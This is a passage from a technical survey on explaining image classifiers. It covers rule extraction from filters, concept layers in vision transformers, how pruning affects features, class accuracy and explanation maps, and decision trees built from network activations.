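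If a hospital wants to know why the network it already uses misdiagnosed a patient, rules from a retrained copy may not explain the error. They may give the same diagnosis for a different reason, or a different diagnosis. This problem matters little to a hospital that has yet to choose a system, because it can use the retrained filters and the rules together as its classifier and has no other network to explain.

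There is also evidence that tying filters to single classes can make networks less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered the filters' average class selectivity, which they measured much as Zhou and colleagues did in their ablation study. In a ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, average selectivity was 0.35 after ordinary training. Lowering it to 0.22 improved test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Raising it reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a much stronger setting reduced accuracy to about 25 percent.

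Elite BackProp and the sparsity loss caused no such damage, perhaps because the networks trained with them had few classes to separate and started from good filters. Liang and colleagues' results fit the idea that the number of classes matters. Their training slightly improved accuracy on datasets with ten and six classes but reduced it from 69.8 to 67.8 percent on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Nobody has tested the sparsity loss with more than 43 classes.

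### A concept layer for vision transformers

Vision transformers have no filters to assign. They cut an image into square patches (196 in the usual version) and represent each patch by a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. An extra list of 768 numbers collects information from the whole image, and the last layer uses it to choose the class.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace that last layer. Their system, NeSyViT, feeds the 768 numbers into a "sparse concept layer" of 128 units with sigmoid outputs. They train the whole network with a loss that has three parts:

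- The contrastive part compares the units' outputs for different images. It is low when images of the same class have similar outputs and images of different classes do not.
- The entropy part pushes each output z towards 0 or 1. It averages −[z · ln z + (1 − z) · ln(1 − z)], which is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.20 for an output of 0.95.
- The sparsity part is the average output, so it is low when most units are off.

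For an image i and another image p of the same class, the contrastive part is

−ln( exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) )

where z is the list of outputs for an image, scaled to a standard length, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 1 and the batch contains a bedroom, a second bedroom with a similarity of 0.9 to it, and a kitchen with a similarity of 0.1. For the first bedroom, the fraction is 2.46 / (2.46 + 1.11) = 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the kitchen also had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.69.

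On the seven sets of images, the rules that FOLD-SE-M learned from the rounded outputs averaged 98 percent accuracy and 11.85 conditions. A plain vision transformer averaged 92.86 percent accuracy, 5.14 points less. Half of that difference comes from the ten indoor scenes, where the rules were 94 percent accurate and the transformer was 76 percent accurate. On the traffic signs, the rules were 1 point less accurate than the transformer.

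The rules probably don't explain the gain, since they use only on-or-off values from a network that has already processed the image. The contrastive training is a more likely cause, because the plain transformer was trained with the usual classification loss. An ordinary classifier on top of the 128 units would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the training, but Padalkar and Gupta do not report one. They also give no fidelity figures. NeSyViT has no classification layer apart from the rules, so there is no original answer for the rules to match.

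Three units are enough to separate bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, but only one has a label with a clear meaning, "bed". The other two respond to a mixture of things. Padalkar and Gupta attribute this to the transformer, whose units combine information from many regions of the image. The training may also contribute, because its contrastive part rewards giving all kitchens the same outputs, whatever objects they contain.

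In their preprint, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) give a rule set for the ten indoor scenes in which two units are labeled "bed". If only the first is on, the rules classify the image as a bedroom. If both are on, a later rule can classify it as a home office, and if only the second is on, the rules can classify it as a waiting room. The combination of the two units seems to encode the class, so a reader who trusts their labels would wrongly conclude that waiting rooms have beds.

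## What pruning does to a convolutional network's features

Elite BackProp and the sparsity loss train a network to rely on few filters. Pruning deletes parts of the network instead, usually to make it small enough to run on a phone or in a car. If those parts were redundant, the remaining filters might be easier to name and the rules shorter. But pruning can also delete filters that one class depends on, or change what the remaining filters detect.

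### Removing weights and removing filters

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. If pruning removes 90 percent of them, about 461 remain, and the filter still produces a feature map. The filter can still be used in a rule, so the layer still has 512 candidate features.

Filter pruning removes a whole filter, its feature map and every later weight that used the map. In VGG16, each filter of the last convolutional layer passes 49 numbers to 4,096 units, so deleting one filter also deletes 200,704 weights in the first fully connected layer. Deleting half of the filters leaves 256 as candidates for the explanation's rules and removes more than 51 million of the network's 138 million weights. *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also favors filter pruning for a practical reason, which is that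 pruning individual weights leaves scattered zeros, and these need special hardware to make a network run faster.

Pruning leaves fewer filters for rules to use, but it doesn't guarantee shorter rules. ERIC's most accurate rule set for road scenes used only 33 of the 512 filters, so deleting the other 479 would not remove any of its conditions. Pruning is more likely to help when a rule set uses near-duplicate filters, such as the eight cabinet filters in one of NeSyFOLD's rule sets. If pruning deletes a filter with no near-duplicate, the new rules may need several weaker conditions to replace one good one.

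### Choosing which filters to remove

Pruning by weight size takes the least computation. It deletes the filters whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. Pruning by activation tends to delete filters whose feature maps are close to zero on most images. Neither criterion takes the network's predictions into account.

A more direct test is to ablate each filter in turn and measure the loss of accuracy. This is slow in a large network, so Li and colleagues use an estimate:

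importance of filter k = | aₖ · ∂L/∂aₖ |

where aₖ is the filter's activation and L is the classification error. The product estimates how much the error would change if the activation dropped to zero. Three invented filters show how the criteria can disagree:

| Filter | Total weight size | Average activation | Gradient of the error | Estimated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 20 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
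| tree trunk | 30 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| sky | 40 | 8 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Pruning by weight size or by activation would delete the bed filter first, while pruning by the estimate would delete the sky filter first. The estimate also varies with the order in which the network processes the images. Li and colleagues calculate it five times and measure how much each filter's rank changes. The ranks of unimportant filters change the most, so the team treats an unstable rank as another sign that a filter can be pruned.

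### What a filter is for

In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) repeatedly deleted the filter whose removal reduced accuracy the least, measuring the remaining filters again after each deletion. Measuring again is slow, but it matters because a filter can become essential once its duplicates are gone.

Researchers deleted 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer before accuracy fell from 57 to 54 percent. To see what the network had lost, they displayed the nine image patches, out of a million, that activated each filter most, and sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups. Pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group, so it mostly removed redundant filters, which is what a shorter rule set would need.

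Of the first 20 filters deleted from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. They don't give the share of colour filters in each layer, which is needed to judge how strongly the counts support this conclusion.

They also measured how much accuracy each class lost when they removed a filter, and described the filter by the classes that lost the most and the least. For one filter in the fifth layer, the most affected classes included "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", and the least affected included "mailbag" and "altar". The patches that activated this filter most showed smooth elliptical curves. A second filter mattered most for classes with an insect's or a bird's head, and a third for long objects such as oboes and banjos. A person still has to find what the classes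 have in common, but the list, unlike the patches alone, gives evidence of which classes depend on the filter.

*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) describes the reverse of deleting a filter. The experiment keeps one filter's weights to the output and silences all the others, which shows the classes that filter can indicate by itself rather than the classes that depend on it. Each filter mainly recognised a small cluster of classes. One filter in the seventh layer of a VGG-11 network, trained on 100 classes of small photographs, had five separate clusters of 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1 classes.

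### Why overall accuracy can hold while a class suffers

Some filters matter to only a few classes, such as the bed filter in the ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. A pruning procedure that ranks filters by their effect on overall accuracy might delete such a filter early and damage those classes.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured such damage from weight pruning. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each pruning level and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They counted a class as affected if the change in its accuracy differed significantly from the change in overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

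| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some affected classes did better than average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Gains spread over many classes can therefore hide heavy losses in a few.

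Much of the measured effect of 30 percent pruning may be ordinary variation. At a 5 percent significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as affected through chance alone. Merely storing the weights with less precision, which left accuracy at 76.65 percent, gave 58 affected classes and changed the answer for 2,019 images. Ordinary variation cannot explain the 637 classes affected at 90 percent pruning.

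Many of the images that a network classifies differently after pruning are also difficult for people. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Among the images whose classification changed, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. About 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9 percent of the others. Some of the apparent harm from pruning therefore involves images with no clear correct answer.

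Pruning also affects rare cases more. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that the celebrity photographs most affected by compression disproportionately had rare attributes. But *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) cites a proof that pruning distorts accuracy between classes even when the data are balanced. It also cites a theory that links the damage to an image's distance from the boundary between two classes. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to end up on the wrong side.

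Filter pruning can cause a loss of accuracy that reinforces itself. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2025) studies methods that trace each class score back through the network and credit every filter with its contribution. When a class loses accuracy, the filters that support it receive less credit. Those filters fall in the ranking and are deleted in the next round, which lowers the class's accuracy further.

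To interrupt this cycle, Yasui and colleagues monitor the harmonic mean of the class accuracies. Two classes at 90 percent have a harmonic mean of 90 percent, but 100 and 80 percent give 88.9, and 100 and 0 give 0. If the mean falls after a round, the method halves the number of filters it deletes. Once it is down to one filter at a time, it tries up to ten candidates and deletes the one whose removal leaves the highest mean. In VGG16, its average accuracy across pruning rates was about 15 percent higher than that of earlier methods of this kind.

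When pruning harms some classes more than others, the harm is easy to miss in the extracted rules. If pruning makes a network misclassify many bedrooms, ERIC's new tree for "bedroom" can reproduce those mistakes and so have high fidelity to the pruned network. The problem would show only in the accuracy for that class. In NeSyFOLD's ordered list, other classes can also be affected, because images that no longer satisfy the bedroom rule pass to the rules below it.

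### Tracing the damage to one class

Li and colleagues built CNNPruner, an interactive program, to find and repair such losses. In one case, they pruned a network with six convolutional layers that sorts photographs into buildings, forests, glaciers, mountains, seas and streets. Its overall accuracy fell only from 86.10 to 85.16 percent, but its accuracy on buildings dropped sharply in the last two rounds of pruning. The program listed 168 test images that the network had classified correctly before those rounds but misclassified after them, and 40 of them showed buildings. Of the 159 images that it had misclassified before but classified correctly after, only 10 showed buildings.

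For two of the misclassified buildings, they compared guided backpropagation pictures of the filters in one layer. The plan had deleted filters 0 and 5, which were the least important on average but gave clear pictures of the buildings. Filters 1 and 6 gave noisier ones. Li and colleagues went back two rounds, deleted filters 1 and 6 instead, and repeated both plans ten times:

| | Original plan | Revised plan |
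|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.18% | 85.30% |
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |

The repair mostly moved errors from buildings to other classes. The average numbers of changed images imply that the revised plan classified about 21 more buildings correctly but only about 4 more images overall, so it must have classified about 17 fewer images correctly across the other five classes. Accuracy on mountains had risen by 11.62 points under the original plan, which Li and colleagues attribute to the removal of a filter numbered 5 that responded to sea and ice in photographs of mountains. If this is the filter they restored for buildings, keeping it improves accuracy on buildings but reduces it on mountains.

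They also chose the filters by studying test images and then measured the improvement on the same test set, which biases the comparison towards the revised plan. Still, the case shows why a filter's average importance is a poor guide to its place in a rule for one class.

### Do the remaining filters keep their labels?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether weight pruning destroys recognisable features. In each round, they removed 20 percent of a ResNet-50's remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They then compared the feature maps of 2,048 late filters with labelled regions in photographs. A filter counted as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeded 5 percent.

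In three networks with different starting weights, the number of interpretable filters held steady until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. It then began to decline gradually, at about the same point as accuracy. Frankle and Bau conclude that weights unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for this kind of interpretability. Removing them didn't make the network more interpretable.

The number of interpretable filters can stay steady while individual filters change. After pruning had removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable filters remained so, and about 70 percent of those matched the same concept as before. Only about 56 percent of the originally interpretable filters therefore kept their labels, so anyone who prunes a network this way has to label its filters again. If filters keep their labels independently of one another, a rule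 with three named conditions would keep all three only 18 percent of the time.

Part of this turnover may come from the retraining, which began almost from scratch. Frankle and Bau suggest that retraining briefly from the trained weights might preserve more of the original features. They left filter pruning to future work.

*Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes an experiment that reset the remaining weights to their initial random values after each round of pruning. The number of interpretable neurons rose even before any retraining, and these neurons matched simple concepts such as colours. The choice of which weights to delete apparently preserves some of what the network learned.

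A unit's match with a concept doesn't show that the network uses that concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and argues that removing all of them would probably do little harm to airplane recognition. A pruned network could therefore keep filters that match "airplane" but classify airplanes from other evidence.

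Damage appeared much earlier by a different measure. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* Accuracy was 84.15 percent before pruning and 83.99 percent with 70 percent of the weights gone. They used an algorithm that breaks the activations for a class into ten recurring patterns and shows image crops for each one. Before pruning, the main patterns for "parachute" were bright canopies against the sky. From 30 percent pruning onwards, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70 percent, most were mixed or irrelevant.

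This result seems to contradict Frankle and Bau's, but Suwal and colleagues examined patterns spread over many filters in a smaller network, and they judged one class by eye. After pruning, individual filters could keep their best label while the combinations of filters that indicate a parachute become less clear.

### Class activation maps as layers are pruned

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, deleting a filter from the last convolutional layer removes that filter's term from the class activation map and changes nothing else in the map until the network is retrained. In the earlier bedroom example, deleting the desk filter removes the −0.8 in the top right corner and raises the score from 2.7 to 2.9. Deleting a filter from an earlier layer can alter every map that depends on it.

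In *L2PF*, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021) show such changes in ResNet-20, a network that sorts very small photographs into ten classes. They trained a second network to select which filters to delete, one layer at a time from the last layer backwards. The pruned network had 3.84 times fewer weights, and its accuracy fell from 90.8 to 89.9 percent.

Vemparala and colleagues display maps for three images after several stages of pruning, before retraining. The original network misclassified a car as a deer. After one late layer was pruned, the highlighted region moved towards the boot of the car and the classification became correct. The classifications of a ship and a truck stayed the same throughout, but the highlighted region for the truck became narrower, which they attribute to the network's smaller capacity. These examples show that the highlighted region can change while the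 classification stays the same, but three images are too few to show how often this happens.

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured how much pruning shifted Grad-CAM maps for 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin lesions. They used four methods to prune up to 95 percent of the weights in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. For each image, they calculated the intersection over union between the top 20 percent of pixels in the map before pruning and the top 20 percent after. Two random selections of 20 percent of the pixels would score about 0.11.

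Removing the smallest weights preserved the maps up to moderate levels of pruning, after which the score fell sharply. With SNIP, which keeps the weights that affect the training error most, the score declined gradually. Khalid and colleagues trained the networks after pruning with SNIP but not after removing the smallest weights, so the pruning criterion may not be the only reason for the difference. Accuracy generally fell earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, whatever the pruning method.

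When the maps deteriorated, it was mainly because the gradients connecting features to classes collapsed. The features themselves remained active. A filter can therefore still activate for the same X-rays after the network has stopped using it for the diagnosis, and a rule condition based on that filter would look as well supported as before.

### A comparison across networks and levels of pruning

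In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) compared two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B-32 and SwinV2), all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested each network over almost the whole range of sparsity, the share of weights removed.

Each round of pruning deleted the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights across the whole network, then retrained the network from its current state with the original learning-rate schedule. Sparsity should be 20 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 89 percent after ten. The procedure is not designed to remove whole filters, so the study concerns the quality of the evidence in the feature maps, not the number of features a rule can cite.

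Cassano and colleagues used three kinds of map for the convolutional networks. One was Grad-CAM. Another, guided Grad-CAM, adds the finer detail of guided backpropagation. The third, integrated gradients, adds up each pixel's effect on the class score as the image changes gradually from black to the actual photograph. They then compared the maps with outlines of the objects in VOC2012, a standard collection of photographs, using two scores between 0 and 1:

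relevance mass accuracy = relevance inside the outline / total relevance

relevance rank accuracy = number of the top K pixels inside the outline / K

where K is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose an image has ten pixels and the object covers four of them, with relevances of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Outside the object, two pixels have relevances of 4 and 2, and the rest have 0. The mass accuracy is 9/15 = 0.6. The four highest values are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and two of them lie inside the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

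For the ResNets, both scores stayed about the same or rose as pruning reduced accuracy. Each network also had what Cassano and colleagues call a sweet spot, a level at which accuracy and the map scores improved together:

| Network | Sweet spot for accuracy and maps | Best sparsity for finding objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15% | 85% |
| ResNet50 | 25.8% | roughly constant |
| ViT-B-32 | none | 40%, 60% and 90% |
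| SwinV2 | 50%, but not for every map | not reported |

In the transformers, most scores fell along with accuracy, but attention maps remained stable, and SwinV2's Grad-CAM scores rose between 87.5 and 98.5 percent sparsity.

The last column of the table comes from a test that doesn't use classes. An algorithm picks an image patch whose features resemble few others, which is likely to be part of an object because background patches tend to resemble one another. It then adds similar patches and draws a box around them, and the test compares this box with the real object. ViT-B-32 did much worse on this test above 95 percent sparsity, but the ResNets did not.

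Cassano and colleagues suggest that pruning may make the maps of convolutional networks clearer even as accuracy falls. But both scores reward a map for highlighting the object, whether or not the network identifies it correctly. In one of their examples, the unpruned ResNet50 classified a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon, and its maps highlighted the fish's body. With more pruning, the label changed to "chameleon" and then to "Komodo dragon", while the maps increasingly marked the scales and the pattern of a net. Because the scales lie inside the fish's outline, a map that marks them can score well even when they lead the network to label the fish a lizard. And if a network does use the net, a map that accurately shows this would score lower.

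The third part of the study tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images that people classify almost perfectly, such as silhouettes and images with false colours or added noise. Accuracy generally fell with pruning, but it fell less in the smaller networks of each kind. ResNet18 improved on silhouettes after rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, on the colour set after round 3 and on false colours after round 4. With 17 sets, four networks and many rounds, some isolated improvements would occur by chance.

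The same doubt applies to the sparsity levels that gave the best results. Cassano and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so a peak at a single level could be an accident of one run. It is also unclear how deleting 20 percent of the weights per round leads to sparsities of 15 and 25.8 percent. For ResNet18, the best level for maps (15 percent) is also far from the best level for finding objects (85 percent). The results therefore don't establish a general level of pruning to use before extracting rules.

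The earlier studies that Cassano and colleagues review also disagree. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023), Ghosh and Batmanghelich found that Grad-CAM maps shifted from objects to the background as sparsity increased. Another study found no significant relationship in GoogLeNet, and a third found that light pruning improved explanations of a VGG network while heavy pruning made them worse. Cassano and colleagues say their own study is limited because it used only two networks of each kind, one pruning technique and gradient-based maps.

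Ten rounds of pruning also put a network through the training schedule ten extra times, which could change its maps even without pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this in vision transformers by giving an unpruned network the same extra training as the pruned ones. In 10 of 14 comparisons of neurons, features and maps, the extra training alone had at least as large an effect as pruning 70 percent of the weights. Without such a control for the ResNets, the improvement at their sweet spots can't be credited to pruning alone.

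### Pruning to find the circuit behind one filter

Pruning can also help explain a filter when the aim is to preserve that filter instead of the network's accuracy. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) remove everything a chosen filter doesn't need, leaving a circuit, a small part of the network that still computes nearly the same activations for that filter.

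Hamblin and colleagues prune individual kernels instead of whole filters. A kernel is the grid of weights that a filter applies to one of the feature maps it receives, so each kernel is a single connection between two filters. Their preferred criterion for ranking kernels resembles CNNPruner's estimate, but it measures the effect on the chosen filter's activation instead of the classification error. They keep the top-ranked kernels and don't retrain the network, because retraining could create a circuit that the original network didn't contain.

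They applied this to 60 filters in each of several networks, ranked the kernels using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and compared activations before and after pruning. Ranking kernels by gradient-based criteria preserved the activations better than ranking them by weight size. One filter in the third layer of AlexNet depends on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit with 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the originals. The filter's synthetic image looked complicated, but the circuit's main path apparently detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. The activations of other filters deteriorated quickly under pruning, so not every feature has such a short explanation.

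The method can also test whether a filter with two apparent meanings has a hidden common one, as Cammarata suggests for the unit that responds to cats and cars. Hamblin and colleagues studied a filter that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to have sparse weights. They pruned it once to preserve its response to terriers and once to preserve its response to metal. In both cases, the other response deteriorated first as they pruned more. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. When they instead split the same images into two random groups and pruned for each, the two circuits were nearly identical.

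This filter therefore seems to combine two separate computations, and a rule that treats it as one condition hides the difference between them. A rule could in principle use one condition for each circuit, though Hamblin and colleagues did not extract rules. However, a circuit that reproduces a response may not be the one that produced it, the same problem that Khakzar and colleagues found in critical paths.

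Pruning can find a small circuit in a network, but an ordinary pruned network does not necessarily make simpler decisions. Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces a transformer's decisions about one class. On average, this set contained 15.0 percent of the network's nodes before pruning and 15.8 percent after pruning 70 percent of the weights and retraining. The pruned network's circuits had about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

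Zhang also used circuits to locate where pruning harmed individual classes. Pruning without retraining lowered accuracy on "American alligator" from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring the deleted weights inside that class's original circuit brought it back to 92. Across 100 classes, restoring weights this way recovered 93 percent of the lost accuracy, while restoring a similar number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 percent.

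### Rules before and after pruning

No published study appears to extract rules from the same convolutional network before and after pruning. FEB-RE comes close, but it merges units in small fully connected networks. Elite BackProp trains convolutional networks to have sparse activations, which shortens the extracted rules, but it doesn't delete filters.

Pruning fully connected networks before extracting rules predates the system by Kodavanti and colleagues. In an example from *NeuroRule: A Connectionist Approach to Data Mining*, pruning left a network with 7 inputs, 3 hidden units, 2 outputs and 17 connections. Even that network was hard to express as rules, because a unit with seven inputs can need many long rules. NeuroRule therefore also grouped the hidden activations into a few discrete values before writing the rules.

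Among studies of convolutional networks, *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns* (2020) comes closest to shortening the list of features. Its network recognises patterns on the Sun's surface that precede the emergence of magnetic regions. During training, the researchers repeatedly deleted the half of the last layer's filters that correlated least with those patterns, until four remained. If each filter were treated as either on or off, the four would have only 16 combinations, few enough to list in full, but the researchers interpreted the filters directly and did not turn them into rules.

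## Decision trees that weigh features

Rules that treat each filter as either on or off ignore how strongly it activates, so they treat a small crowd and a large one alike. Two research groups have built decision trees that keep the strength of each activation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, assign each part of an animal a share of the class score. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, replace a network's last layers with a small tree that weighs activations against each other.

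### Filters that match parts of an animal

Filters in ordinary networks often respond to mixtures of parts and textures, so it would mean little to say that one of them contributed 2 percent of a score. Zhang and colleagues therefore modify the last convolutional layer, add another on top of it, and train both with an extra penalty called the filter loss. For one filter, it is

loss = −Σ p(μ) Σ p(x|μ) · log( p(x|μ) / p(x) )

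where x is the filter's feature map for an image and μ is a possible location of the part. A map of 14 by 14 positions has 197 possibilities, one for each position and one for "the part is absent". The probability p(x|μ) is high if the map has a single peak at μ, or no activity when the part is absent. The double sum is the mutual information between maps and locations, which measures how much a map reveals about where the part is. A filter that responds to fur all over a cat has many peaks and a high loss. A filter that responds only to the cat's head has a low one.

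This training needs no annotations of parts, but someone must match the filters to parts afterwards. Zhang and colleagues labelled every filter by hand for one collection of photographs. For the other two, they used existing annotations and assigned each filter to the closest landmark. One of these collections has only four landmarks for birds (forehead, nape, breast and tail), so a filter for wings would be assigned to one of those.

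Like Elite BackProp, the method explains a retrained network. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier layers from a network trained on ImageNet but trained the new layer and the fully connected layers from scratch. The filter loss does not work with ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output.

### One prediction as a weighted sum

The fully connected layers combine features in a complicated way overall, but in a simple way for any one image. Each of their hidden units either passes on its total or replaces a negative total with zero. Once the image fixes which units do which, the class score is a weighted sum:

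S = Σ gₖ(i, j) · aₖ(i, j) + b

where gₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation aₖ(i, j), and b is a constant.

Suppose the score for "bird" is

S = 2 · max(0, head + feet − 1) + 3 · max(0, wings − 1)

A photograph of a standing bird might have activations of 2 for head, 1 for feet and 0 for wings. The second term is then zero, and the score is 2 · head + 2 · feet − 2 = 4. A photograph of a flying bird with activations of 0.5 for head, 0 for feet and 3 for wings has a score of 3 · wings − 3 = 6. The same network thus applies weights of 2, 2 and 0 to head, feet and wings in the first photograph, and 0, 0 and 3 in the second. Zhang and colleagues call such a set of weights the rationale of a prediction.

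To get one weight per filter, Zhang and colleagues average the gradients over the map, as Grad-CAM does, and multiply the result by the filter's total activation. They justify this simplification by noting that each map has a single peak. It is accurate only if the gradient at the peak is close to the average over the map, which may not be the case when the network responds differently to a head at the top of the picture than to one at the bottom.

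### From single images to decision modes

A separate set of weights for each photograph is a local explanation. To get a general one, Zhang and colleagues merge photographs with similar weights into groups, which they call decision modes. They build one tree for each category:

1. Make a node for every training image of the category and give it that image's weights, scaled to a length of 1.
2. For a pair of nodes, find the weights that are most similar on average to those of all their images, measured by cosine similarity.
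3. Drop the filters that do little to predict the class scores of these images. A penalty on the number of filters keeps the list short.
4. Merge the pair that most improves the objective, relative to the number of images in it.
5. Repeat until no merger improves the objective.

The objective balances two aims:

log E = Σ [log P(xᵢ) − log Q(xᵢ)] − |V|

P(xᵢ) measures how well the current tree separates image i of the category from all other training images, Q(xᵢ) measures the same thing for the initial tree, and |V| is the number of modes directly below the root. Each merger removes one mode, which adds 1 to the objective, so a merger is worthwhile if it lowers the sum of log P by less than 1.

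If a second standing bird had weights of 2 for head and 1 for feet, its cosine similarity to the first would be 0.95, and the merged node would have weights of about 0.81 for head and 0.58 for feet. The flying bird's similarity to both is 0, so it would probably stay in another mode until late in the merging.

Nodes near the root describe what many photographs have in common, and each leaf describes one photograph. For a new image, the method calculates the network's weights and goes down the tree, choosing the most similar child at each node. Hada and colleagues point out that this is a clustering tree, not a decision tree in the usual sense. Its branches have no conditions to check, and following them requires gradients from the network.

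At the chosen node, each filter's contribution is its weight times its activation, and a part's contribution is the sum of its filters' contributions. For the standing bird, the head contributes 4 and the feet contribute 2, so their shares are 67 and 33 percent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, a head filter contributes 2.32 percent, a torso filter 1.21 percent and a feet filter 0.72 percent. The shares for parts use absolute values, so a pie chart doesn't show whether a part raised or lowered the score.

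### Few modes or accurate ones

Zhang and colleagues tested the trees on six animal categories from PASCAL-Part, 30 from ImageNet, and 11,800 bird photographs, which they treated as a single category. Each network only had to distinguish one category from random other images. The table gives results for the modes directly below the root.

| Network | Images | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Score error | Overlap |
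|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 30 animals | 96.7% | 94.4% | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| VGG16 | 6 animals | 95.4% | 94.2% | 0.052 | 0.22 |
| VGG16 | birds | 96.5% | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| VGG-M | 6 animals | 94.2% | 95.7% | 0.053 | 0.35 |
| VGG-M | birds | 96.0% | 97.2% | 0.036 | 0.44 |
| VGG-S | 6 animals | 95.5% | 92.7% | 0.047 | 0.33 |
| VGG-S | birds | 95.8% | 95.4% | 0.045 | 0.40 |
| AlexNet | 6 animals | 93.9% | 90.7% | 0.055 | 0.37 |
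| AlexNet | birds | 95.4% | 94.9% | 0.044 | 0.47 |

The score error is the average difference between the tree's score and the network's on images of the category, divided by the range of scores. The overlap compares each filter's contribution at the mode with its contribution under the image's own weights, dividing the smaller by the larger. A contribution with the wrong sign counts as zero.

VGG16 has only about four or five modes below the root, few enough to study one by one. They predict the score well, but their overlap of 0.21 to 0.23 means that they poorly identify the filters that produced it. The overlap rises further down the tree and reaches 0.65 in the hundredth layer for the 30 animals, but that layer has about 400 nodes, so identifying the filters more accurately requires many more modes, each less general.

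The overlap is always 1 at the leaves because each leaf uses the weights of one image. Yet the leaves classify less accurately than the general modes. For VGG16 on the 30 animals, their accuracy is 87.8 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for the general modes. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method looks for what images of one category have in common and is not designed to separate them from other images.

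To check the estimated contributions of parts, they removed the activations of all filters for a part, measured how much the network's score fell, and compared the drop with the tree's estimate. For birds, the error at the general modes ranged from 0.004 of the average score for the forehead to 0.028 for the breast. As printed, the formula averages positive and negative differences, so overestimates on some images could cancel underestimates on others. The test therefore supports the tree's estimates of a part's average importance more than its explanation of any one image.

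Zhang and colleagues name two further limits. The filter loss makes filters match parts only roughly, so unrelated things can activate a filter in difficult images. The modes also leave out filters with small contributions.

### Splits that add up evidence

Hada's method produces an ordinary decision tree, with a condition at every branch, and does not retrain the network. Hada and colleagues divide the network into a feature part, which runs up to the last convolutional layer, and a classifier part, which consists of the fully connected layers. The tree replaces only the classifier part. At each split, it calculates

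w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z are activations, the w are weights and b is a constant. If the result is at least zero, the image goes to the right, and otherwise to the left. Each leaf has a class.

A decision tree that splits on weighted sums of features is called oblique because the boundary between the two sides of a split is slanted, while a split on a single feature gives a boundary parallel to an axis. The tree is sparse if most of the weights are zero. In an illustration with two features, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) compare a tree of single-feature splits, which has 15 leaves and 4 percent error, with an oblique tree that has 5 leaves and 2 percent error.

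Suppose a split between streets and forest roads is

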